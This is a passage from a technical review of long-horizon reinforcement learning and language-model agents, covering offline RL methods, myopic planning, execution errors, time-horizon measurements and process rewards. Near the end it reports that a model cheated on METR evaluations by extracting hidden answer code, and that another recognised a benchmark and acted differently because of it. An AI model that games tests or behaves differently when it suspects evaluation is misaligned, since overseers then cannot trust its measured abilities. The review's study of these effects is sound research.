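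SHARSA, Park and colleagues' method, does both. Its high-level policy learns to imitate the recordings and proposes 32 subgoals. A value function trained with n-step returns scores these subgoals, and the agent pursues the highest-scoring one using a low-level policy that also imitates the recordings. Double SHARSA also scores 32 candidate actions at the low level.

The table gives average success rates at the end of training, with a billion transitions for the cubes and puzzles and 100 million for the maze. SAC+BC is a standard method that combines one-step value updates with imitation. HIQL combines one-step updates with a hierarchical policy.

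| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| SAC+BC | 0% | 16% | 16% | 36% |
| Best of the four standard methods | 0% | 19% | 16% | 76% |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | 0% | 71% | 36% | 91% |
| Hierarchical imitation | 27% | 5% | 4% | 27% |
| HIQL | 22% | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| SHARSA | 21% | 96% | 71% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | 16% | 98% | 72% | 68% |

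No method mastered all four tasks, and the best choice depended on the task. With the cubes, only hierarchical policies succeeded. In the maze, n-step returns worked best without a hierarchy. The puzzles needed both. Subgoals that only imitated the recordings barely helped there, but choosing among them with a value function raised success from 5% to 96% with 20 buttons.

The averages don't show that some goals ended in complete failure. SHARSA reached one of the five cube goals 99% of the time, but each of the other four 6% of the time or less. Every method failed on the same one of the five goals with 24 buttons. More data didn't always help. SHARSA's success with the cubes fell from 36% at 100 million transitions to 21% at a billion.

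These results are strong evidence that long horizons were a large part of the problem, since the n-step version of SAC+BC did far better than the original on three tasks with the same network size. They don't show that long tasks are inherently impossible to learn, and the horizon-free learning theorems suggest otherwise. A two-level hierarchy reduces the build-up of errors but doesn't eliminate it. If n stays the same, making a task ten times as long also makes the chain of value updates ten times as long.

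### When the penalty falls outside the window

Training an agent on shorter stretches of a task can remove information it needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives an example in which an agent moves along a chain and chooses between a greedy and a patient action at each state. The greedy action earns 1 point and the patient one earns nothing, but an agent that has been greedy even once receives a large penalty at the end.

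Suppose there are ten choices and the penalty is 100. Being greedy throughout earns 10 − 100 = −90, while being patient throughout earns 0. But a learner that adds up only the first ten rewards gets 10 for greed and 0 for patience, so it learns to be greedy. More data of the same kind won't change this. A larger penalty won't either, although it makes the mistake worse, because the learner's total leaves the penalty out.

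Later segments may include the penalty, but that doesn't necessarily help. Nidadala and Guthi assume that the recorded agent was mostly greedy. Once it has been greedy, it will incur the penalty whatever it does next, so being greedy again still gains a point. In recordings of such runs, every short segment makes greed look better, including those that contain the penalty.

This learner ignores everything beyond its window, like a depth-limited planner that assigns a value of zero to the last state it reaches. The methods of Park and colleagues add an estimate of what comes later, so the penalty can lower the value of earlier choices. With n = 5 and no discounting, the second half is worth 5 − 100 = −95 if the agent was greedy in the first half. Five greedy steps at the start therefore score 5 − 95 = −90, while five patient steps followed by a patient second half score 0. The estimate solves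 the problem if the recordings include patient segments.

N-step returns can still fail when the recorded actions are not close to optimal within each short segment. Suppose the recorded runs start at different points along the chain, and each is either greedy throughout or patient for one step and then greedy. From the start of the chain, the 5-step return for a patient first step is 4 − 95 = −91, which is worse than the −90 for a greedy first step. The 5-step return counts the later greedy steps against the patient one, so it misses the fully patient plan worth 0, which one-step updates can find by joining patient steps from different runs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SHARSA and other n-step methods assume near-optimal actions within each segment.

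Nidadala and Guthi propose a condition for safe shortening called H-sufficiency, where H is the segment length. It requires that any two policies with different full returns produce different distributions of visible segments. The condition fails, for example, if the first choice decides the final reward, every segment starts after the choice and ends before the reward, and the states in between look the same whichever choice was made. The segments then contain no information about which choice was better.

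Taken literally, this condition isn't enough. The earlier example meets it because greedy and patient runs look different in every segment, yet the learner still prefers the wrong one. Nidadala and Guthi list a further condition that deals with this case, that short returns must rank policies in the same order as full returns. A designer can rarely check either condition without already knowing a good deal about the long-run results. In practice, the safest test is to score the finished agent on complete runs.

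### Moving the reward instead

Return redistribution moves a task's rewards earlier without splitting the task. Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced the idea in *RUDDER*, presented in 2019. They train a recurrent neural network to predict, at each step of a run, the run's total reward from what has happened so far. The reward for each step is then the change in that prediction.

Suppose an agent at the fork chooses the walk in half of its runs and there is no discounting. Before the choice, the network predicts the average total, 5.5 points. After the first step of the walk, the prediction rises to 10, so that step earns 4.5. If the agent takes the single point instead, the prediction falls to 1, so taking it earns −4.5. The remaining steps of the walk earn nothing because the prediction stays at 10. Each run's new total is its old total minus 5.5, so the runs rank in the same order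 as before.

With perfect predictions, an agent could choose well by looking only at the next reward. This has nearly the same effect as shaping with a good potential, but the network learns the scores from finished runs, so the designer doesn't have to supply them. The designer also doesn't have to choose subgoals or a window length.

The network still has to learn which early steps lead to success, and this may be as hard as the original problem. If it can detect success only at the end of the path, the reward stays at the end. If no run has ever reached the prize, there is no reward to move to earlier steps.

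### Joining routes in the middle

A newer approach keeps subgoals but avoids step-by-step value updates. Suppose an agent earns 1 point when it reaches a goal, and nothing else. If the goal is d steps away and nothing is random, its value is γᵈ. The value of a route through a subgoal w is then the product of the values of its two halves, which gives the update used by Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*:

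V(s,g) ← max over w of V(s,w) × V(w,g)

With γ = 0.99, a subgoal 40 steps away has a value of 0.669, and a goal 60 steps past the subgoal has a value of 0.547 when measured from the subgoal. Multiplying the two gives 0.366, the correct value for a goal 100 steps away. Combining estimates this way can double the distance they cover in each round of updates, so a 4,096-step route needs 12 rounds at best. One-step updates need 4,096 rounds, and 64-step returns need 64.

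When an agent takes the maximum over thousands of possible subgoals, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Park, Oberai and colleagues therefore consider only subgoals that lie between the start and the goal in the same recorded run, and replace the maximum with a softer version. When they used random subgoals instead, performance dropped substantially.

The experiments compared the method with one-step updates and Monte Carlo learning on the humanoid maze and the two button puzzles. Monte Carlo learning uses the number of steps each recorded run took, rather than a chain of estimates.

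| Task | One-step updates | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| 20 buttons | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| 24 buttons | 13% | 37% | 51% |

The method also matched n-step returns with the best n for each task, without anyone having to choose n, but it didn't beat Monte Carlo learning in the maze. The researchers left out the eight cubes because no method without a hierarchical policy had made real progress on them, so faster value updates don't remove the need for a hierarchy there. The standard methods' scores match the earlier study's results after 1 million training steps rather than 5 million, so the figures in the two tables aren't directly comparable.

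Random outcomes cause a different problem. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a teleporter that sends an agent to place A or place B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. With γ = 0.99, the teleporter is worth 0.938 on average. But the recordings include a transition to A, and the update treats it as one that the agent can choose. It therefore gives the teleporter a value of 0.980, as if the trip always took two steps. An agent with a reliable four-step route, worth 0.961, would wrongly choose the teleporter, and more recordings wouldn't correct the error.

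Chowdhury and colleagues address this problem by combining the joining of routes with a one-step update from temporal-difference learning, the method that Transitive RL replaced. The update averages over the places the agent might land after a single step, so a lucky outcome isn't counted as one the agent can reliably produce. It also works when no recorded run contains both the start and the goal. In addition, their method gives less weight to goals that the agent could reach only after a lucky outcome. Across 19 tasks, some with randomness and some without, it had the highest average success rate.

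### Subgoals that the agent can reach

A good subgoal helps little if the low-level policy can't reach it, and what that policy can reach changes as it learns. In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) reward the high-level policy for choosing subgoals with predictable results. A neural network predicts where the robot will be after ten steps of pursuing a subgoal, and the high-level policy receives less reward if the predictions are widely spread.

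Srivastava and Jerath trained a four-legged robot on three tasks for 5 million steps, with five runs per method, and compared S3 with two earlier hierarchical methods, HIRO and HRAC. In Ant Fall, the robot has to push a block into a gap and cross over it, and a bad push can't be undone. S3 succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 6% for HIRO and 0% for HRAC. In the other two tasks, pushing a block out of the way and walking through a maze, the difference between S3 and the better of the two earlier methods was well within the variation between runs. Srivastava and Jerath expect S3 to help most when a small mistake can be irreversible. The results fit that expectation, but one clear gain in three tasks is weak evidence for it.

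The bonus was designed as potential-based shaping so that it wouldn't change the best policy. But its potential depends on the subgoal as well as the state, and the published algorithm doesn't add the potential back when it chooses a subgoal. The bonus may therefore make the agent permanently more cautious, which could be useful in Ant Fall but harmful where the best route is risky. A predictable subgoal also isn't necessarily worth reaching. In the room with two doors, the bonus doesn't help an agent choose between them if it can reliably walk to either one.

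## Do language-model agents fail at long tasks because they are short-sighted?

Short-sightedness explains some failures of language-model agents, mainly in older models that choose each step by how good it looks at the time. But these models still fail at long tasks when someone gives them the whole plan, so poor foresight can't be the only cause. The best current models can run a simulated business for a year without losing track of it.

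A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and what has happened so far, chooses an action such as running a command or sending an email, receives the result, and chooses again.

### Reasoning as greedy choice

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the case for short-sightedness in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to a "step-wise greedy policy":

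π(s) = argmax over a of û(s,a)

Here û(s,a) is a score for how good action a looks in state s, such as how plausible it seems as a next step. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest score. In their view, better reasoning improves the scores but doesn't make early choices depend on what happens later.

The paper's first proposition generalizes the fork. If û ranks action a above action b, then for any number M there is a task in which the greedy agent earns 0 and the best plan earns M. In the proof, neither action earns anything immediately, but b leads to a reward of M one step later, which the agent never reaches because it takes a.

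Beam search, which keeps the B best partial plans instead of one, has the same weakness because it ranks them by their total score so far. Suppose one good action scores 0 at first and B + 1 decoys each score 1. The decoys fill the beam, and the search drops the good action before reaching the later reward. The paper's experiments use a beam of 8, so nine decoys are enough.

Lookahead solves the first of these tasks. By simulating each action and the step after it, a planner finds the reward of M and chooses b. Wang, Wu and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but it has a depth of 2 in the notation used for the fork, because the planner adds up two rewards.

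An appendix proves that deeper lookahead can fail in the same way. In this part of the paper, a lookahead of k steps adds up exactly k rewards. The agent faces a series of choices between a good route and a decoy, and both earn nothing for k steps. At step k + 1, the good route pays Rmax, the largest possible reward. The planner sees a tie, and û breaks it in favour of the decoy. Over H steps, the planner loses at least

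Rmax × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 steps, a lookahead of 3 and a largest reward of 1, the loss is 24 points. With a lookahead of 9, it is 9 points, but only because fewer rewards fit into 100 steps. The planner still misses all of them.

The propositions about greedy choice and beam search depend on the scores being wrong about the future. An agent that chooses greedily still acts optimally if it scores actions using V*. The thesis therefore depends on the empirical claim that a language model's judgement of a good next step leaves out most of that step's consequences.

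### Traps at the first step

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the claim on agents that answer questions by searching a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links, for example, a film to its director. The agent starts at something the question mentions and follows links until it reaches an answer. Each agent received a part of the graph that contained at least one route to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure.

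The researchers looked for "myopic traps", which are first steps that score near the top immediately but leave the answer much further away or impossible to reach. The table compares four ways of choosing steps. Its last column covers only ComplexWebQuestions, one of three question sets, and averages over four models and two agent designs. The other columns combine all three sets.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Correct answers |
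|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The best evidence that early choices caused the failures comes from an experiment that fixed every agent's first step. The methods performed about equally well when that step was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap.

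The trap rates are weaker evidence. Traps have high immediate scores by definition, and the single-step agent always takes the action with the highest immediate score, so part of its 55.6% trap rate comes from the definition. The rates also don't predict success very well, since beam search chose more traps than the single-step agent but answered more questions correctly.

The experiment also made the single-step agent follow the greedy rule. The results show that the rule works badly in these graphs, but they do not show that a language model follows the rule when it can reason freely before acting.

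### How FLARE works

FLARE, the method Wang, Wu and colleagues propose, stands for "Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation". It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that tries out many continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Before each move, it does the following:

1. The language model proposes up to eight actions in the current state.
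2. The program simulates a route of up to three steps, adding newly reached states to a search tree.
3. The language model scores the whole route by comparing it with others. If the route closely resembles one it has already scored, the program reuses that score.
4. The program uses the score to update the average for every action on the route, including the first.
5. After 16 simulations, the agent takes the first action with the highest average, then starts again from the new state.

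Within the tree, the simulation follows the action with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + 1.4 × √[ln N(s) / (N(s,a) + 1)]

Q(s,a) is the action's average score, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term favours actions the search has seldom tried. After ten visits, an action with an average of 0.6 from six tries gets a total of 1.40, while one with an average of 0.4 from a single try gets 1.90, so the search tries the second action next.

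Step 4 lets a bad ending count against the action that led to it, which single-step choice and beam search can't do. Llama 3.1 8B is a smaller and weaker model than GPT-4o, but Llama using FLARE beat GPT-4o using single-step choice in five of six comparisons.

FLARE needs to simulate what its actions would do. That is easy in a knowledge graph, where a link always leads to the same place. But an agent about to email a supplier would have to predict the replies, because it can't send the email 16 times to compare them. Errors in those predictions could make deeper search worse, as they did for the planners with learned world models.

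The questions also need too few steps to test long-range planning. Those in ComplexWebQuestions typically need two to four links, and those in a second set, WebQSP, mainly need one or two, so a three-step search covers most or all of the route. In a task with hundreds of steps, FLARE would rely on the language model to judge whether an unfinished route was promising, and this kind of judgement is unreliable according to the greedy thesis.

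### Do reasoning models already look ahead?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers or acts, and is usually trained with reinforcement learning to do this well. It could avoid greedy choices in two ways. It can look ahead in its chain of thought by describing the likely results of several actions and comparing them. Training can also make early steps more likely if they led to success later, so the model's probability of taking a step comes to reflect that step's consequences.

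Wang, Wu and colleagues' own results offer some support for this. They also tested agents on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. A standard prompted agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without explicit search. With 200 tasks per method, the difference between 77.8% and 77.4% is less than one task.

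The paper says the trained agent has partial lookahead, but argues that such an agent plans during training and can't properly revise early commitments later. This limitation may matter in some tasks, but it made almost no difference in ALFWorld, where training and search appear to give an agent much the same foresight.

The main experiments used four old models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3.1. The newer GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. An agent that always took the most attractive next step would probably do badly at these games.

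A model could score highly either by simulating the future or by having learned which kinds of steps tend to lead to good results. Unfamiliar traps could help distinguish the two, because learned habits are less likely to help there. Wang, Wu and colleagues' test would be more informative with current reasoning models, longer routes and traps unlike those in the models' training.

### Errors in carrying out a known plan

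An agent that knows the best plan can still fail to carry it out. If it gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time.

Turning this formula round gives the longest task that an agent can complete with probability s, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) do in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

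H = ln s / ln p

The task length H at which an agent succeeds half the time is about 69 steps for an agent with 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps for one with 99.9%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the two agents, even though the second can complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

Unreliable execution can also make a farsighted agent look impatient. If the agent at the fork has a 1% chance of failing at each step of the walk, it should choose like a perfectly reliable agent with γ = 0.99, even if it doesn't discount future rewards. It should therefore take the single point if the prize is more than 229 steps away. Better planning would lead to the same choice, so getting the agent to walk further would require making it more reliable.

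Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment in which models had to carry out a plan but not make one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received the next word in the plan, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, saw its rate of mistake-free runs fall below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Short-sightedness can't explain this failure, because the model didn't have to choose a plan.

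The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of past answers with one that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A long record affected larger models less, but a record full of mistakes still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue text in the way it began.

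Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the record left out their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn afresh.

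Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, equivalent to about one mistake per 10,000 steps. These results are for models available in 2025, so they don't show the limit of today's models.

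### Lost context and failure to recover

An agent can fail in more ways on real tasks than when adding numbers. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made tasks longer by adding steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together.

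In all four settings, success fell sharply beyond a certain task length, which differed between settings. Some of the decline would occur even if longer tasks caused no new kind of failure. For example, an agent that completes each of five independent tasks 80% of the time will complete all five only 33% of the time.

A language model then classified the failures, using seven categories in two groups:

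- Failures during the run made up 72.5%. They include misreading the surroundings, misunderstanding the instructions, planning badly and building on earlier mistakes.
- Failures that reflect the agent's design made up 27.5%. They include losing information that no longer fits in its context (the text the model can read at one time), ignoring a constraint that is still there, and acting on false assumptions.

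Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory errors become dominant as tasks get longer. That gives the short-sightedness thesis some support. But the 72.5% doesn't measure short-sightedness, because planning is only one of four categories in that group, and even a planning error may have nothing to do with foresight. In one of their examples, an agent looks for the most popular answer on a web page but forgets to sort the answers by popularity.

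The classifications are also approximate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two human experts' classifications of 40 failed runs scored 0.61. In a separate check, the language model and one human scored 0.84. The model is therefore a good substitute for that person, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement between experts. A single run can also fail for several reasons. An agent that deletes a database backup before the data transfer is complete has made a short-sighted choice, but it might have done so because it ignored an earlier instruction.

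Running out of context seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot an order or misread a delivery date. These failures had no clear link to when the context filled up. Some models went into long "meltdown" loops and rarely recovered.

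An agent that can recover from its mistakes doesn't need to be nearly as accurate as one that can't. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but immediately notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. In the knowledge graphs, FLARE recovered from its first error more than five times as often as single-step choice did, though still less than a third of the time. Looking ahead is most useful before irreversible actions, because the agent can't recover from those mistakes.

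### How long a task can current agents complete?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It isn't how long the model can keep working.

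In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In early 2025, the leading model's 50% horizon was under an hour.

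A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. If its 50% horizon were 40 hours and its mistakes came at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours and its 99% horizon about 35 minutes. Real mistakes don't come at a constant rate, but the example shows why the horizon for someone who needs dependable work may be much shorter than the 50% figure.

The horizon has also become harder to measure because models sometimes cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

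Models do worse on tasks that require judgement and have no answer a program can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument doesn't require a long sequence of actions, so poor long-range planning probably doesn't explain that result.

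Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's criticism applies more to using the chart for messy real work than to METR's measurements on its own tasks.

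Long business simulations test more directly whether an agent can stay on course. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and deal with late deliveries and refund demands. The best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of declining performance. Andon Labs also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders than in the 2025 version, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the models.

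In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra led the September results with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Claude Opus 5 ($11,182). Andon Labs finds that the top models also tend to be good at getting low prices from suppliers, so the remaining differences partly reflect business skill.

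新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a test of running a vending machine business for a year. The model recognised the test, remembered details from the paper about it, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the setup. It placed only small orders, which saved money at first but cost more over the year because they didn't qualify for wholesale prices. The model's suspicion that the business wasn't real explains these orders at least as plausibly as short-sightedness does.

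The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has models come up with their own ideas for real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 had lost money after 77 hours, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

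These losses aren't good evidence of short-sightedness, because many sound businesses lose money in their first three days. Ranking agents by profit after 77 hours also favours those that spend little, even if spending more would pay off within a year. An agent with perfect foresight would score best by ignoring everything after the 77 hours, as in the version of the fork where the designer measures only the first three steps.

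## Do step-by-step rewards help train language-model agents for long tasks?

Step-by-step rewards help most when an agent almost never finishes a task and a program can reliably score its steps. The gains are usually smaller when the scores are less reliable, and a badly chosen step reward can reduce an agent's success rate to almost zero.

An outcome reward is a single number for the whole run, usually 1 if the result passes a check and 0 if it doesn't. A process reward scores the intermediate steps.

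### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Most recent systems for training language-model agents use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or something close to it. The model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens or weakens the actions in attempt i according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and one passes. The mean is 0.125, so the passing attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from them.

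On long tasks, groups of attempts often contain no success. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and can't repair a mistake completes a 300-step task about 5% of the time. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TEV* that, at that rate, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is 92%.

Even when one run in a group succeeds, the seven failures all get −0.38, whether the agent went wrong at the first step or the last. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) adds that an outcome reward gives every step in a run the same credit, so training can't distinguish useful actions from redundant or wrong ones. Two runs with the same outcome may also differ in whether their intermediate work meets the task's conditions. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) tries to address this by scoring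 that work separately.

### Scoring individual steps

A learned judge, often another language model, can rate steps in almost any task, but its mistakes become part of the reward.

Another option is to estimate the chance of success before and after each step and reward the change. VinePPO does this by letting the model continue several times from each state and counting the successes. Like GRPO, it works poorly when success is rare. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, three continuations will all fail 86% of the time, giving an estimate of zero.

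If a task has definite right answers, a program can check the steps. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, tried this on three puzzle games, using programs that can solve them. An action earns 1 point if the solver would have chosen it, 0 if it is legal but not the solver's choice, and −1 if it is illegal. The table gives the share of games that a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved after each kind of training.

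| Training | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Estimated chance of success (VinePPO) | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Solver's score for each step | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

These gains are large, but the reward wasn't the only difference between the methods. During training with the solver, the model proposed four actions in each state and the program carried out one of the best, so the model also saw more promising positions. The methods also used different amounts of computation. The benefit was much smaller outside the games. After training on mathematics and all three games, models rewarded with the solver's scores averaged 52.8% on seven general reasoning tests, while models given outcome rewards averaged 51.3%.

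The solver's scores don't come from a potential function, so an agent that maximized their sum could collect points by going back and forth, like the bicycle that rode in circles. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by setting γ = 0 and comparing only actions proposed in the same state. The agent then relies on the solver for foresight, as it relies on the overseer in Farquhar and colleagues' method.

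### Judged subgoals for web agents

Few real tasks come with a solver. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) instead used a judge to train agents that carry out tasks on websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro splits each task into subgoals and decides when the agent has reached them. For example, the subgoals for checking a to-do list on the code-hosting site GitLab are to log in, find the list, review it and open the first item.

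The training method, MiRA, turns these judgements into a measure of progress. Suppose a successful nine-step run reaches the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4. Its progress is 1/3 at step 2, 2/3 at step 4 and 1 at step 9, and rises in a straight line in between. A neural network learns to predict progress from the agent's past actions and the current page. The agent then receives a bonus proportional to

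P(next state) − P(current state)

where P is the predicted progress.

On the 165 tasks of the WebArena-Lite benchmark, an agent based on Gemma 3 12B succeeded 43.0% of the time with MiRA and about 35% without the progress bonus. This is the fairest comparison because the rest of the method stayed the same. The rise from 6.4% in the paper's abstract is larger, but it includes the gains from first imitating successful examples. Subgoals can also help without any training. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1% when it used them as a checklist while working.

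Completing the subgoals is only a rough guide to whether a run succeeds. In a check against actual results, about 40% of successful runs skipped at least one subgoal, and about a fifth of runs that completed them all still failed.

MiRA's bonus resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't keep its guarantee. The formula leaves out the discount factor γ and doesn't set the final potential to zero, so a run that fails near the goal can keep most of its bonus. Wang, Gooding and colleagues accept a looser guarantee because exact potentials are rarely available for tasks like these.

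The trained agent got stuck in about 21% of runs, compared with 33% for the agent that had only imitated examples, but it ended about 31% of runs with a wrong result. The researchers think that training encouraged agents to finish even when unsure, and that the judge of final success often checked whether the agent was on the right page but not the details of its answer. Other trained agents developed the same habit, so the progress bonus may not be the cause.

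### Checking proofs line by line

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, so it can replace a fallible judge. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used Lean to score each command, or tactic, in a proof. If the proof is correct, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05 and the rest score −0.1.

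Training combines these scores with the usual outcome advantage. If every attempt in a group fails, the outcome advantage is zero, but the tactic scores still discourage errors twice as strongly as they discourage valid steps. The table shows how many problems the model STP-Lean solved on two benchmarks with 64 attempts per problem.

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
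| Outcome reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Adding tactic scores to the outcome reward raised performance by 1.3 points on MiniF2F but did not improve it on ProofNet. Tactic scores alone did worse than the outcome reward on both benchmarks.

One reason may be that Lean checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful. In one failed proof, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into an equation and then called a procedure that couldn't handle the problem. Lean accepted all the substitutions and reported an error only at the end, so the substitutions got the smaller penalty even though they didn't help prove the result.

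Kim and Yun relate their scores to an ideal potential, the chance that the model can complete the proof from its current point. A good estimate of that chance would not rise over nine pointless substitutions. Their fixed scores only coarsely approximate the ideal potential, and Kim and Yun don't claim that the shaping theorem applies.

### Exact shaping cancels out within a group

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* follows the theorem much more closely. Its agents control simulated robot arms, so they aren't language-model agents, but the potential comes from a model that reads images and text. The model compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal. A network learns a score from these choices, and that score is used as the potential, which is set to zero at the end of a run.

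The models were small, and in tests on seven tasks their choices were correct only 48% to 75% of the time. Adding a score learned from such choices directly to the reward interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks. Using the score as a potential instead improved on the sparse reward in all five. In a separate test where every choice was deliberately wrong, the agents still learned to earn the real reward, though more slowly than with accurate choices.

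This protection has a drawback for agents trained by comparing whole attempts. All eight attempts at a task start in the same state, so without discounting, exact shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount. If all eight fail, their totals are still equal and every advantage is still zero. The robot arms avoid this problem because their algorithm learns a value for each action in each state, so it can use the potential before any run succeeds.

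### TEV and measured progress

TEV gives up exact invariance to solve this problem. In Hu and colleagues' training tasks, a program first creates the correct finished result, such as a retailer's clean sales database, then damages the data and gives the agent the damaged files. Because the correct output of each stage is known, the program can score the agent's files from 0 to 1 after every turn. Each part of the work earns no more credit than the weakest part it depends on, so a correct total calculated from a wrong table earns nothing.

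The score is the potential Φ, and the reward for a run is

R = (1 if the run passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

Hu and colleagues ran 24 groups of eight attempts at a data-warehouse task. None of the 192 attempts passed, so an outcome reward would have given the model nothing to learn from. The progress scores, however, differed within every group.

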